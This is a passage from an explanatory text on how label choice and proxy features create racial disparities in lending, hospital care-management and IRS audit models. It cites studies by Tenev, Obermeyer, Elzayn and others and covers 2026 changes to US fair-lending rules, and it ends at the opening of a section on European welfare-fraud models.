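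If the lender refuses 200 people, as the officers did, all 200 will come from the 500 with the higher score, 400 of whom belong to the group. If some unrelated feature breaks the ties, the model refuses 32% of the group and 8% of everyone else. It refuses a slightly larger share of the group than the officers did, although it is never given anyone's ethnicity. It also refuses some people outside the group because they live where group members live.

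### What happened with real mortgage applications

In *De-Biasing Models of Biased Decisions* (2024), Tenev, an economist at a US bank regulator, ran a test of this kind on 2,067,993 real mortgage applications from 2018. Lenders had denied 6.5% of the applications overall and 9.5% of those from Hispanic or Latino applicants. Nobody knows how much bias those decisions contained, so Tenev added a known amount by changing randomly chosen approvals of Hispanic or Latino applicants to denials until their denial rate had doubled. An XGBoost model then learned to copy the altered decisions from ordinary facts such as credit score, debt, income, property type and county.

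Tenev also tried three ways to remove the bias. One penalised the model during training if its scores were associated with ethnicity. The other two included ethnicity during training, then scored each applicant twice, once as Hispanic or Latino and once as not. One of these used the average of the two scores, weighted by each group's share of the population, and the other used the more favourable score. The cutoff in each case kept the overall denial rate close to that of the altered data.

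| | Denied, Hispanic or Latino | Denied, others |
|---|---|---|
| Original decisions | 9.5% | 6.2% |
| Altered decisions used for training | 19.3% | 6.2% |
| Model without ethnicity | 17.3% | 6.4% |
| Model with a penalty on association | 10.9% | 6.9% |
| Average of the two scores | 13.5% | 6.7% |
| More favourable of the two scores | 13.6% | 6.7% |

Leaving ethnicity out removed very little of the bias. Some of the 17.3% may come from the cutoff, which can widen a difference between groups, as it did in the invented example. Still, this model denied more Hispanic or Latino applicants than any alternative did, including among people the real lenders had approved.

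Including ethnicity in training and cancelling its effect later worked better, because the model can then attribute the extra denials to ethnicity, which lets the lender remove them. When ethnicity is missing from the data, the model spreads its effect over county, property type and whatever else goes with ethnicity, where nobody can separate it from legitimate information about risk. The penalty produced the smallest gap, but also by far the least accurate ranking of applicants, and it was the worst at finding the people whom lenders had originally denied.

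The remedy also has to match the way the officers discriminated. In a second test, Tenev denied applications from the neighbourhoods with the largest Hispanic or Latino populations. The more favourable of the two scores then left about two-thirds of the false denials of Hispanic or Latino applicants uncorrected, because the bias had affected everyone in those neighbourhoods. Averaging over county as well as ethnicity worked much better, but it lost any information about risk that county provided, and a lender would have to suspect the location bias first.

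### Who gains when a model predicts default better

A model that predicts default can still infer an excluded trait from the permitted features if groups default at different rates for reasons those features miss, even though it doesn't inherit the officers' verdicts directly. Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues (2022) called this triangulation in *Predictably Unequal?* and distinguished it from flexibility, a model's ability to fit the real relationship between the permitted features and default.

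"Predictably Unequal? The Effects of Machine Learning on Credit Markets" used about nine million US mortgages issued from 2009 to 2013, each labeled 1 if the borrower fell at least 90 days behind within three years. It compared the scores each borrower received from logistic regressions and a random forest trained on the same features, without race. The forest predicted default better. It gave a lower risk than the logistic regression to roughly two-thirds of white and Asian borrowers, but to only about half of Black and Hispanic borrowers.

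Both kinds of model match the overall default rate, at least approximately, so if the better model rates some borrowers as safer, it must rate others as riskier. Fuster and colleagues simulated a market in which lenders compete on interest rates. The forest slightly increased the number of people who got a loan and slightly narrowed the gaps in approval rates, but it widened the gaps in interest rates, both between racial groups and within them. They attributed these changes mainly to the forest's flexibility.

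This result and Tenev's are compatible. Tenev's labels included a penalty for ethnicity that no permitted feature could explain, so a model could fit them only by inferring ethnicity. Labels that record actual defaults probably contain much less of this kind of penalty. The borrowers who fare worse under the random forest may be riskier than the old model indicated, but that would not settle whether a higher rate is fair. The data cover only people who received a mortgage, so they provide little information about applicants whom lenders turned away.

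### Predicting default, ranking applicants or predicting profit

Predicting default is only one of a lender's possible aims. Some lenders mainly want to rank borrowers accurately from safest to riskiest. A common measure of this is the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen defaulter has a higher risk score than a randomly chosen repayer. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking. Another measure is the KS statistic, which is essentially Durand's efficiency index applied to scores.

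A lender that approves the safest 60% of applicants only needs to rank them, but one that uses the break-even cutoff of 16.7% also needs accurate default probabilities. If a faulty model halved every score, its AUC would not change, but Ben's 25% would become 12.5% and he would get a loan on which the lender should expect to lose money.

The third option is to predict profit. Suppose one applicant has a 2% risk of default and would repay early, bringing in 50, while another has a 12% risk and would bring in 1,500 in interest and late fees. The lender would lose 5,000 if either defaulted.

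First applicant: 0.98 × 50 − 0.02 × 5,000 = −51

Second applicant: 0.88 × 1,500 − 0.12 × 5,000 = 720

A model trained to predict default ranks the first applicant higher, while one trained to predict profit ranks the second higher. Profit is closer to what most lenders want, but a model trained on it will give higher scores to people who pay fees, stay in debt or accept a high rate without shopping around, even if no one at the lender decided to seek such customers. The profit label also depends on the prices the lender charged in the past, so it goes out of date when prices change.

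### Costs in training or in the cutoff

In the running example, a bad loan costs five times what a good one earns. The lender can use this ratio to set the cutoff, as it has so far. It can instead apply the ratio during training, by counting the training loss for each defaulter five times, and then refuse anyone who scores above 50%.

Elkan's 2001 paper gives a formula relating the two. To make a program with a 50% cutoff behave as if the cutoff were c, the lender multiplies the number of repaid loans in the training data by c / (1 − c). If c is one in six, the multiplier is 0.2, so the lender keeps one repaid loan in five or, equivalently, counts each default five times. But Elkan advised against this with the standard methods of the time, because changing the balance of cases had little effect on the models that Bayesian and decision-tree methods produced. The paper recommends training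 on the data as they are and calculating the best decision from the resulting probabilities.

Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, arrives at similar advice by another route. If q is the true probability of default, and training counts defaulters w₁ times and repayers w₀ times, a model that fits perfectly will report

s = w₁q / (w₁q + w₀(1 − q))

With weights of 5 and 1, Ana's 11% becomes 38% and Ben's 25% becomes 62%. At a cutoff of 50%, the lender still approves Ana and refuses Ben. The two approaches are equivalent so far.

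Weighting errors during training can give different results from adjusting the cutoff afterwards, because training software usually minimises the loss plus a penalty for complexity. The penalty is meant to stop the model from fitting accidents in the data, and it doesn't scale with the weights as the loss does. Changing the weights therefore changes which distinctions between people the model keeps. Gans describes a case in which two kinds of applicants who belong on opposite sides of the cutoff end up with nearly the same score, and no later choice of cutoff can separate them.

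The paper proves that, under certain conditions, training on plain probabilities is at least as good for every possible set of costs. One condition is that the weights make additional information less valuable to the training process. Gans points out that this condition can fail when a weight exceeds 1, as the 5 does here. Weights of 1 and 0.2 express the same ratio and avoid the problem, though the data then count for less against the penalty. The result also assumes that whoever uses the scores can apply the right cutoff. If a hurried employee finds probabilities hard to use, building the costs into the model may work better.

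Another exception is a model too simple to be right about everyone. Weights can make such a model more accurate near the cutoff, where accuracy matters most. Still, plain probabilities seem the better default for a lender whose software applies the cutoff. When the loss on a bad loan changes with the collateral or the economy, the lender can adjust the cutoff instead of retraining the model.

### Equally accurate models that refuse different people

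Two models that are each wrong about 100 of 1,000 applicants can disagree about as many as 200, because they may be wrong about different people. These differences have ordinary causes, such as the random samples used to train a random forest. If rent payments and phone bills predict default equally well, one model may rely mostly on rent and another mostly on phone bills. An applicant with a good record on only one of them is then approved or refused depending on which model the lender happened to keep.

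Equally accurate models can make different decisions about the same applicant, which makes it harder for a lender to say that the decision followed from the evidence. It also lets the lender choose between them. Suppose two equally accurate models both approve 80% of white applicants, but one approves 60% of Black applicants and the other 68%. The *adverse impact ratio*, one group's approval rate divided by the other's, is 0.75 for the first model and 0.85 for the second. The second model is a *less discriminatory alternative*, and the lender can choose it without losing accuracy.

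Little was known about how hard lenders look for such models before *The Fair Lending Model* (Black, Bogen and colleagues, 2026), which reports interviews with 35 engineers, lawyers, vendors and regulators. Every regulated lender in the study had a team for this work. The team first checks the features, often sorting them into green, yellow and red lists, and then compares outcomes between groups for the models that affect customers most. Except for mortgages, lenders generally don't know their applicants' race, so they test for discrimination by estimating it from surname and neighbourhood. The same kind of estimate can let a flexible model discriminate.

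If the comparison shows a problem, most lenders remove one feature at a time, retrain, and see whether the gap shrinks. This made sense for a points card, but in a flexible model the remaining features can often replace the missing one. One engineer told the researchers that the method no longer works. A few firms train thousands of candidate models and pick the fairest among those within 1% or 2% of the best performance.

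Firms differ widely in how much accuracy they will give up, and some accept no loss at all. A vendor described modellers who would reject an alternative with a KS of 0.49 because the original had 0.50, although some firms let a model's performance slip by 2.5% or 5% before they retrain it. A KS difference of 0.01 can easily be chance, so refusing to accept it is hard to justify on grounds of accuracy. But one engineer told Black and colleagues that company policy lets executives decide an alternative is not worth its cost, as long as they accept the legal risk of keeping the original model.

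Many firms also keep racial data away from the people who build the models, because they fear that using it in development would count as discrimination. Some engineers were told only that their model had failed and had to change. One bank lets its modellers run an automatic bias check but limits the number of runs, because someone who tried 150 versions could work out the racial data from the results. The sample leaves out small lenders and state regulators, and participants may have described their employers favourably, so ordinary practice could well be weaker than they described.

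One public example is the online lender Upstart, whose model considers education and work history. In 2020, Upstart agreed with two advocacy groups, the NAACP Legal Defense Fund and the Student Borrower Protection Center, that an outside law firm, Relman Colfax, would monitor its lending. The firm found that the model approved Black applicants at lower rates than white applicants, and it identified a version with a smaller gap. Upstart and the firm could not agree on what counted as "equally accurate" or whether the alternative's loss of accuracy was acceptable, and the final report, in 2024, left the question open.

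### Policing the inputs or the outcomes

Bartlett, the finance scholar Adair Morse and two colleagues think the law already contains a usable test for the features a model uses. *Algorithmic Accountability*, their paper, starts from a 1977 Supreme Court case about a prison system that needed strong guards but screened applicants by height and weight. The court accepted strength as a legitimate requirement but rejected the use of height and weight to measure it.

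Their *input accountability test* turns that reasoning into statistics:

1. Check that the thing the model predicts, such as strength or creditworthiness, is a legitimate business need.
2. Split each feature into a part that goes with this target and a remainder that does not.
3. Test whether the remainder is correlated with a protected trait, and reject the feature if it is.

Suppose people who are just strong enough to be guards are 171 cm tall on average, but the women among them average 166 cm and the men 176 cm. Height then fails the test because it predicts sex even among equally strong people, and a height rule turns away women who could do the job. Debt could pass the test even if it lowers one group's approval rate, as long as equally creditworthy people have similar debts whatever their group.

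The test explains what is wrong with refusing everyone in a poor neighbourhood, and it doesn't allow a lender to use a feature just because it predicts default. But it needs the true target, which lenders never see for people they refused, and in very large data sets even trivial correlations become statistically significant. A more basic difficulty, which Bartlett and colleagues list among the challenges, is that features can be combined. In the example of the two districts, district and home ownership are each unrelated to ethnicity, so both pass if creditworthiness is also unrelated to it, but a model that combines them still reconstructs ethnicity.

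In *The Input Fallacy*, the legal scholar Talia Gillis argues that it is a mistake to focus on which features a model uses. Leaving out protected traits fails, she argues, because other features stand in for them, and it can widen gaps between groups. Excluding proxies as well would require deciding which features count as proxies, when almost every feature is correlated with race to some degree. A short list of approved features would be easier to enforce, but it would lose much of the accuracy that might help people overlooked by older methods get credit. Gillis wants regulators to test the model's outcomes instead, by comparing them across similar borrowers and against the outcomes of the lender's previous method.

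Bartlett and colleagues object that tests of outcomes can encourage illegal corrections, such as treating equally qualified people differently by race. The objection has some merit. The least accurate model in Tenev's table has the smallest gap, so a regulator who looked only at denial rates would have chosen it. Comparing similar borrowers also requires a definition of "similar", which again raises the question of which features are legitimate. Still, Gillis has the stronger case about flexible models, because reviewing one feature at a time can't reveal how a model uses them together. The input test remains useful for a simple scorecard, or for a single feature that looks suspicious.

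### US law in late 2026

American law distinguishes *disparate treatment*, deciding on the basis of a protected trait, from *disparate impact*, using a neutral rule that falls more heavily on one group without sufficient justification. A lender accused of disparate impact can defend its rule by showing a legitimate business need, but loses if a less discriminatory rule would meet that need equally well. The searches for alternative models grew out of this doctrine, though Black and colleagues found that lenders worried less about lawsuits than about regular visits from federal examiners.

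From 1977, Regulation B stated that Congress had intended an "effects test" for credit, and its official commentary applied this test to scoring systems. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which now writes the regulation, deleted that language in April 2026. The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) states that the act does not authorise disparate impact claims. The bureau argues that the act prohibits discrimination "on the basis of" certain traits and does not mention effects, unlike the laws on housing and employment. It also worries that the doctrine pushes lenders to take race into account. Most of the roughly 64,500 comments it received opposed the change.

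The rule took effect on July 21, according to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*. A lender that deliberately uses a neutral criterion as a stand-in for race still breaks the law (Financial Services Perspectives, 2026). But in the example of the two districts, the software found the combination without anyone intending it. Under the bureau's reading, the act would not cover that model unless someone could show intent.

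It is uncertain whether courts will accept this reading. The Supreme Court has never decided the point. The CFPB maintains that no other court has specifically ruled on it, while Black and colleagues write that courts have consistently found that the act covers disparate impact. The rule does not change the Fair Housing Act, and the Supreme Court confirmed in 2015 that disparate impact claims are possible under that act. Mortgage lenders can therefore still face such claims, while lenders offering credit cards and car loans might not.

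Federal enforcement has weakened more than the statutes have. The Federal Trade Commission stopped pursuing disparate impact claims in August (Berry 2026, *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*). But in September, fourteen state attorneys general announced that they would keep enforcing civil rights protections, including in lending (Smith 2026, *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*). New Jersey has its own disparate impact rule. The Mortgage Bankers Association has asked a federal court to strike it down, arguing that it forces lenders toward race-conscious choices (Romero 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*).

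The CFPB's rule is also being challenged in court. On October 29, the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed the second suit seeking to restore the old protections (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). For now, a national lender may have no federal examiner asking about less discriminatory models for its car loans, though a state attorney general can still ask.

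## Choosing what to predict, from 2016

A lender looking for a less discriminatory model usually tries other features or software but keeps the same label. In *Big Data's Disparate Impact*, Barocas and Selbst (2016) treated the choice of label as a source of discrimination in its own right. An employer who wants software to find good employees must first define "good" by something on record, such as sales, speed or length of service. These definitions are all sensible, but they favour different applicants. In a 2014 draft, Barocas and Selbst wrote that critics had concentrated on wrong predictions, although there was at least as much danger in how an organisation defines the label. They added that creditworthiness, like being a good employee, is not a given.

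Zuiderveen Borgesius illustrates the point with a company that defines a good employee as one who is rarely late. Poorer people often live further from work, so traffic jams and cancelled trains delay them more. If people with an immigrant background are poorer on average, this definition puts them at a disadvantage even if they do the job better and the company's records of lateness are accurate. *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas* (Barocas and Selbst, 2015), submitted to the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, describes a similar problem with a label for staff turnover. A firm called Evolv found that the distance between home and workplace was one of the best predictors of who would quit. Evolv dropped the feature because American neighbourhoods are racially segregated, but other companies kept it.

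A lender or welfare office that picks a label for its model to predict is therefore deciding who deserves the money, though the choice tends to look technical. Passi and Barocas (2019), in *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, describe three ways the choice of label can harm a group. The chosen quality, such as punctuality, may be less common in the group. Officials may record it less accurately for the group, as when police data contain arrests instead of crimes. Or the available features may predict it less well for the group, so the model makes more mistakes about its members.

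Researchers use the term *label bias* when the gap between label and goal differs systematically between groups. Ordinary testing does not reveal it, because analysts test a model on past cases held back from training, and those cases usually got their labels in the same way as the rest. If the police overlook most offences in one part of town, a model that predicts few offenders there will pass its test.

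### How a team arrives at its label

Sometimes an organisation knows exactly what it is choosing. Passi and Barocas cite financial-aid leveraging, a practice of American universities. A university with $20,000 could pay a year's tuition for one needy student, or it could offer $5,000 each to four wealthier applicants who would otherwise go elsewhere. Each of the four would pay the remaining $15,000 a year, bringing in $240,000 in total over four years. The model predicts how strongly a discount would sway each applicant, and the more accurate it is, the more of the aid goes to people who could have managed without it.

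More often the label takes shape along the way. One of the two researchers spent six months of 2017 working as a data scientist at a large American e-commerce company. A subsidiary, which the paper calls CarCorp, sold car dealers the contact details of people with poor credit who wanted a car loan. Its project manager wanted to improve the "quality" of these contacts so that dealers would keep buying them. The meaning of quality then changed in several steps:

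1. The business staff agreed that a good contact was one who brought the dealer business, and narrowed this down to someone the dealer could finance.
2. Dealers had different standards, so the team planned to predict each dealer's own decisions. But few dealers shared those decisions with CarCorp.
3. Dealers paid close attention to credit scores, so the team decided to predict those. It had them for only about a tenth of its contacts, and only as ranges, because the law barred CarCorp from getting exact scores without the person's consent.
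4. The ranges came from several suppliers and overlapped. Market research and word of mouth suggested that a score above 500 greatly improved a person's chances, so the label became "credit score above 500".

The last step mainly saved the data scientist from having to reconcile the ranges. It did not make prediction easy enough, because many contacts had credit scores from 476 to 525, on both sides of the line. The models did little better than chance in that range, and the company halted the project. A business analyst later explained the failure by saying that people have one reason for good credit and a thousand for bad. By then, the analyst was describing the difficulty of predicting credit scores and no longer mentioned the dealers' needs.

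This is one project at one company, though the researchers saw similar dynamics in other projects there. Had the model worked, someone with a score of 490 and a steady job might have stopped hearing from dealers who would gladly have made the loan, even though no one at CarCorp had argued that such a person was a bad customer.

### A health programme that predicted spending

The best-documented case of label bias comes from American hospitals. Many of them give patients with complex illnesses extra help, such as a dedicated team of nurses and more appointments. This help is expensive, so hospitals use commercial software to find the patients who need it most. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), obtained data that outside researchers rarely get in full: the features, label and scores of one widely used program at a large academic hospital,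 along with the patients' later health.

The main sample consisted of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients from 2013 to 2015. The software used a year of each patient's insurance claims, including diagnoses, drugs, procedures and costs, and excluded race. It was trained to predict the patient's total medical cost in the following year. The hospital automatically identified patients for enrolment if their score was above the 97th percentile. It referred those above the 55th percentile to their doctors, who considered whether the programme would help.

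As a prediction of cost, the score treated the two groups almost equally. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. In the top 5%, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. Illness was another matter. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients 3.8. Black patients also had higher blood pressure, more severe diabetes and worse kidney function than White patients with the same score. If E stands for an average, the two findings are:

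E[cost | score, Black] ≈ E[cost | score, White]

E[illness | score, Black] > E[illness | score, White]

Both can be true because hospitals spent less on Black patients who were equally ill. For patients with the same number of chronic conditions, the difference averaged $1,801 a year. It was still $1,144 when Obermeyer and colleagues compared patients with the same specific illnesses.

Accurate scores make this worse, as a simplified example shows. Suppose hospitals spend $4,000 a year per chronic condition on White patients and $3,200 on Black patients. A White patient with four conditions and a Black patient with five each cost $16,000 a year. A perfect prediction of cost gives them the same score, and only an inaccurate one would put the sicker patient ahead. Leaving out race doesn't help, since last year's costs already reflect the difference in spending.

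Black patients in the sample were sicker than White patients, and the extra spending on them did not keep up with the extra illness. They had 1.9 chronic conditions on average, compared with 1.2 for White patients, and cost $8,442 a year, compared with $7,540. A hospital could easily have missed this, because the higher average cost might make a cost label seem to favour Black patients.

Everyone in the sample had insurance, so a lack of cover cannot explain the gap. Obermeyer and colleagues point to other obstacles that come with poverty, such as long journeys to a clinic or jobs that leave no time for appointments. They also cite evidence that some doctors treat Black patients differently and that many Black patients distrust the health system. In one randomised trial, Black patients accepted more of the recommended preventive care when their doctor was Black. Consistent with this account,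 Black patients in the sample had less planned surgery and specialist care, but more emergency visits and dialysis.

### The same patients under three labels

To see how much the label mattered, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models on the hospital's data. All three used the same method and left out race. One predicted total cost, another predicted avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third predicted how many chronic conditions would flare up. The table describes the 3% of patients each model scored highest in a group held back from training.

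| Label | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the label nearly doubled the share of Black patients, from 14.1% to 26.7%. The models differed much less in how well they found expensive or ill patients. Each model was best at finding what its own label measured, so testing a model against its own label will always seem to support the developer's choice of label.

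The study's best-known figure, a rise in the Black share from 17.7% to 46.5%, comes from a separate exercise rather than from any of these models. The researchers took everyone above the 97th percentile of the commercial score and replaced the healthier White patients with sicker Black patients from below the cutoff, until Black and White patients at the cutoff were equally ill. This measures how far the commercial score was from treating equally sick people alike. The exercise used illnesses recorded after the score was calculated, which no model could have used, so a hospital shouldn't expect a new label to bring the share to 46.5%.

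Doctors did little to correct the score. Only 1.3% of the yearly patient records ended in enrolment, and 19.2% of those enrolled were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have produced 18.3%, a difference that could be due to chance. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health at each score would have produced 26.9%. The doctors saw further details from patients' records, but only for patients the software had selected.

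After the analysis, the researchers contacted the company that made the software. The company repeated the test on 3,695,943 insured patients across the country and found the same problem. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than White patients. The company and the researchers then kept the features and the training process but replaced the label with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost. This reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758 conditions.

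In 2019 this was still an experiment, and the company planned to include improvements in a later version. There is little public evidence on whether it did or what its competitors have changed since. The problem extended beyond one firm. When the Society of Actuaries compared the ten most widely used programs of this kind, it judged their accuracy by how well they predicted cost.

Saving money was part of the programme's purpose, so there was some reason to use cost as the label. But such programmes save money mainly by preventing emergencies, and they increase spending on primary care and help at home. Predicting avoidable costs would have fit the goal better, even for a hospital that cared only about its budget. However it measured sickness, the hospital also had to assume that the sickest patients gain the most from extra care.

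### Which tax returns to audit

The Earned Income Tax Credit is the largest cash-based safety net programme in the United States. It runs through the tax system and tops up the income of low-paid workers, especially those with children. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) checks claims by auditing tax returns. An audit can be hard on a poor household because the IRS often holds back the refund until the audit ends, and a person who does not answer its letters usually loses the credit.

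Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, studied about 148 million tax returns and 780,000 audits, mainly for the tax year 2014. The IRS does not record race, so the researchers estimated it from names and neighbourhoods and calculated ranges that allow for errors in the estimates. Black taxpayers were 2.9 to 4.7 times as likely to be audited as other taxpayers, a gap of 0.81 to 1.34 percentage points when the IRS audited only 0.54% of all returns.

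The gap exists partly because the IRS audits people who claim the credit more often than most other taxpayers, and Black taxpayers are more likely to claim it. But the gap was almost as large among claimants, at 2.9 to 4.4 times. According to Nonprofit Quarterly's *Looking for Tax Money in All the Wrong Places*, Black taxpayers make 21% of the claims and receive 43% of the audits of claimants. Differences in how much tax people owed don't explain this gap either. When Elzayn and colleagues sorted claimants into ten groups by how much tax they had underreported, the IRS audited Black claimants more often in every group.

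The cause was largely what the software was built to find. The IRS has said publicly that the model behind its main programme for auditing claimants is designed to detect overclaimed credits. But a claimant can also cheat by hiding income, which may lower the tax bill by much more than it raises the credit. Suppose the IRS can audit only one of two returns. One claims a child who may not qualify, and an error would cost the government $3,000, all of it credit. The other may hide business income, and an error would cost $9,000, of which only $2,000 is credit.

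| | Chance of finding any error | Expected overclaimed credit | Expected total underpayment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return with a doubtful child claim | 80% | $2,400 | $2,400 |
| Return that may hide business income | 50% | $1,000 | $4,500 |

A model picks the doubtful child claim if it predicts overclaimed credit or whether there is any error, but picks the business if it predicts the total amount owed.

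The choice of what to predict has racial consequences because the two kinds of error are not equally common in each group. Black claimants' returns appeared more likely to break the rules on who may claim a child, while the claimants who hid the most business income were disproportionately not Black. To compare labels, the researchers used nearly 72,000 audits of randomly chosen taxpayers to simulate several ways of selecting returns. Random selection avoids the problem of selective labels, since the IRS otherwise learns about errors only on returns that already looked suspicious. In the simulations, a model that predicted overclaimed credits selected Black claimants for audit more often than others, while one that predicted total underpayment selected them less often.

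The 2023 version of the study also covers the aim of finding any error at all. Tax officials call an audit that finds nothing to correct a "no-change" audit. Selecting returns to minimise these audits tended to raise the audit rate of Black taxpayers, although keeping them rare sounds like good management. Limiting the share of complicated returns among the audits of claimants also tended to raise that rate.

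The IRS had practical reasons for its choice. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Efforts to Address Equity and Efficiency in EITC Audits* reports that the agency can close an average audit of a claimant in five hours, and that the share of improper payments rose from 24% in 2020 to 32% in 2022. Asking by letter for proof that a child lives with the taxpayer costs less than examining a business. Elzayn and colleagues found that targeting total underpayment, while auditing the same number of claimants, would uncover more unpaid tax but make each audit more expensive. An agency with a fixed staff might therefore have to do fewer audits. That limit is budgetary, and Congress could remove it by paying for more examiners.

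The label does not fully explain the gap in audit rates. Black claimants did overclaim credits more on average, but not by enough to account for the gap. The researchers suggest that records used to check who has custody of a child may predict errors less well for some groups than for others. They also found signs that the IRS could narrow the gap by using a different model that still looks for overclaimed credits and finds nearly as many.

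The findings led Democratic lawmakers and others to press the IRS to spend some of its new funding on the problem, as the University of Chicago Law School reported in *Research From Jacob Goldin, Arun Ramesh, Colleagues Fuels Push*. The agency has since acknowledged the disparity and promised to re-evaluate the causes and refine its methods. A commentary on the website Brown Watch, *The IRS Finally Acknowledged that Racial Disparities in Taxpayer Audit Rates*, argues that this is not enough and that the agency should publish the software.

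The IRS keeps the details secret because taxpayers could use them to avoid an audit, and Elzayn and colleagues were not free to describe the few they saw. This is a reasonable argument for hiding which features raise a score, but a much weaker one for hiding the label. A cheat can't work out how to avoid an audit just from knowing that the IRS looks for overclaimed credits, but knowing this allowed the researchers to work out why the audits fell where they did.

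### When more features make decisions worse

More data may not help an organisation that can't change a biased label. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) showed that an extra feature can improve the predictions of such a label but make the decisions worse. With an unbiased label, more data usually does improve decisions, because training can ignore a feature that does not help.

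In their main example, judges want to know whether a person will commit another crime, but the models they have are trained on arrests. Suppose police in one district make an arrest for half of all offences, and police in another for a quarter. In both districts, the people the model scores commit an average of six offences a year. Two people, one from each district, were each arrested twice last year, so the first probably committed four offences and the second eight. Unusual behaviour tends to move back toward the average, so suppose each person's number of offences then moves halfway from last year's number to six.

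| | Heavily policed district | Lightly policed district |
|---|---|---|
| Arrests last year | 2 | 2 |
| Probable offences last year | 4 | 8 |
| Expected offences next year | 5 | 7 |
| Expected arrests next year | 2.5 | 1.75 |

If a model's inputs include the district, it correctly predicts more arrests for the first person, and a judge who reads the score as a risk of crime will detain the wrong person. A model that uses only the number of past arrests gives both people the same score, which is also wrong, but less so.

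The paper proves a general version. Take two models that each predict the label as well as their features allow, one with the extra feature and one without. The change in the average squared error on the *true* outcome from adding the feature is

change in error = V − 2C

V measures how far the extra feature spreads out the scores of people who otherwise look the same (the average variance). C measures how closely those differences in score follow differences in the true outcome (the average covariance). If the label is the true outcome, C equals V and the error falls by V. If the label is biased, C can be smaller than half of V, in which case adding the feature increases the error. V is never negative, so a feature that moves scores in the wrong direction, as the district does here, always increases the error.

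Zanger-Tishler and colleagues also tested this on a synthetic version of the data from the hospital study. They trained two models to predict cost. One used 150 features, including past costs, age, sex and race, and the other used only the 128 that described the patient's current health. They counted how many of the patients each model selected had at least three chronic diseases in the following year. The smaller model selected more of these patients however many places the programme had. It also selected more Black patients. The original software did not use race, so part of the improvement may come from removing a feature that hospitals would have left out anyway. Past cost is the more useful example, because it is an obvious feature to include when predicting future cost but adds little information about illness beyond the diagnoses.

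This is consistent with Tenev's mortgage experiment. Including ethnicity in training helped to remove bias there because Tenev cancelled its effect before making any decision. Leaving a feature out can work, and so can training on it and then removing its influence. Training on it and using the scores unadjusted is harmful.

An organisation cannot tell which features to drop from its ordinary records, because they show how a feature relates to the label but not how it relates to the outcome the organisation cares about. The researchers illustrated this with 25,918 felony arrests from a large American county, for which they had to invent the true rates of reoffending. Leaving out the district helped if people arrested in heavily policed areas were less likely to reoffend than others of the same age and with the same criminal record, and hurt if they were sufficiently more likely to. Deciding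 which assumption is plausible takes knowledge of policing.

### What a better label costs

Obermeyer and colleagues concluded that label bias is fixable, and their experiment with the manufacturer partly supports this. The obvious remedy is to measure what the organisation cares about and train on that, but this takes more work. Insurance claims already contain every patient's costs. To measure health, the researchers had to link the scores to diagnoses, laboratory results and blood pressure readings in the hospital's records, and decide how to combine them.

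For taxes, the better label comes from random audits that examine a return almost line by line. These audits take so much work that they made up only about 2% of audited returns for 2014, and because the IRS picks people at random, many of those audited have done nothing wrong. A lender can get unbiased repayment labels by approving loans at random, as Monedo did, but two-thirds of Monedo's random loans went bad. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues suggest a cheaper compromise: measuring the true outcome for a small group. Even if the group is too small to train a model, its data can show which features to leave out of a model trained on the convenient label.

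A better label can also have a weaker form of the same bias. A chronic condition enters a patient's record only after a doctor has diagnosed it. In the hospital sample, Black patients were sicker than White patients but made fewer outpatient visits (4.3 a year against 4.9) and nearly twice as many emergency visits. People who see a doctor mainly in emergencies probably have more unrecorded illnesses. The obstacles that lowered spending on Black patients would then also lower their recorded illness counts.

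Suppose the patients in two groups have five chronic conditions each, and doctors have recorded 90% of them in one group and 75% in the other. The recorded counts are then 4.5 and 3.75 on average, and a model trained on them will still rank the second group as healthier. If Black patients' records were incomplete in this way, the true gap in illness at equal scores was larger than the 4.8 against 3.8 in Obermeyer and colleagues' main finding. The 84% improvement is less certain, because it was also measured in recorded conditions and so left out any remaining bias due to unrecorded illnesses.

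Blood tests and blood pressure readings depend less on a doctor's judgement, and they confirmed that Black patients were sicker at the same score. But hospitals also have these results only for patients who come in. A hospital could invite a random sample of patients for a full examination, much as the IRS audits random taxpayers, although patients who distrust doctors would be the most likely to decline.

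Some critics think that choosing better labels does not go far enough. In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) object to the whole practice of using machine learning to make decisions about individuals by predicting their future, and argue that its problems are serious enough to put its legitimacy in doubt. The objection is strongest where an organisation could do without the prediction, for example by giving a benefit to everyone who meets a published rule. It is harder to apply to a programme with room for only a few patients in every hundred, because somebody has to choose them, and a doctor who chooses without software also relies on some idea of need and on the same incomplete records.

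## Welfare checks trained on past investigations, disclosed from 2020

Welfare offices, like tax authorities, learn about errors mainly from the cases they check. Several European agencies have trained models on the results of these checks and used the models' scores to choose whom to check next. Outsiders knew little about how these models worked until July 2020, when the Dutch data protection authority published a technical description of one. Letters to the Dutch parliament, a newsroom's requests for documents and a French court case have since revealed much more.

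### How findings become labels

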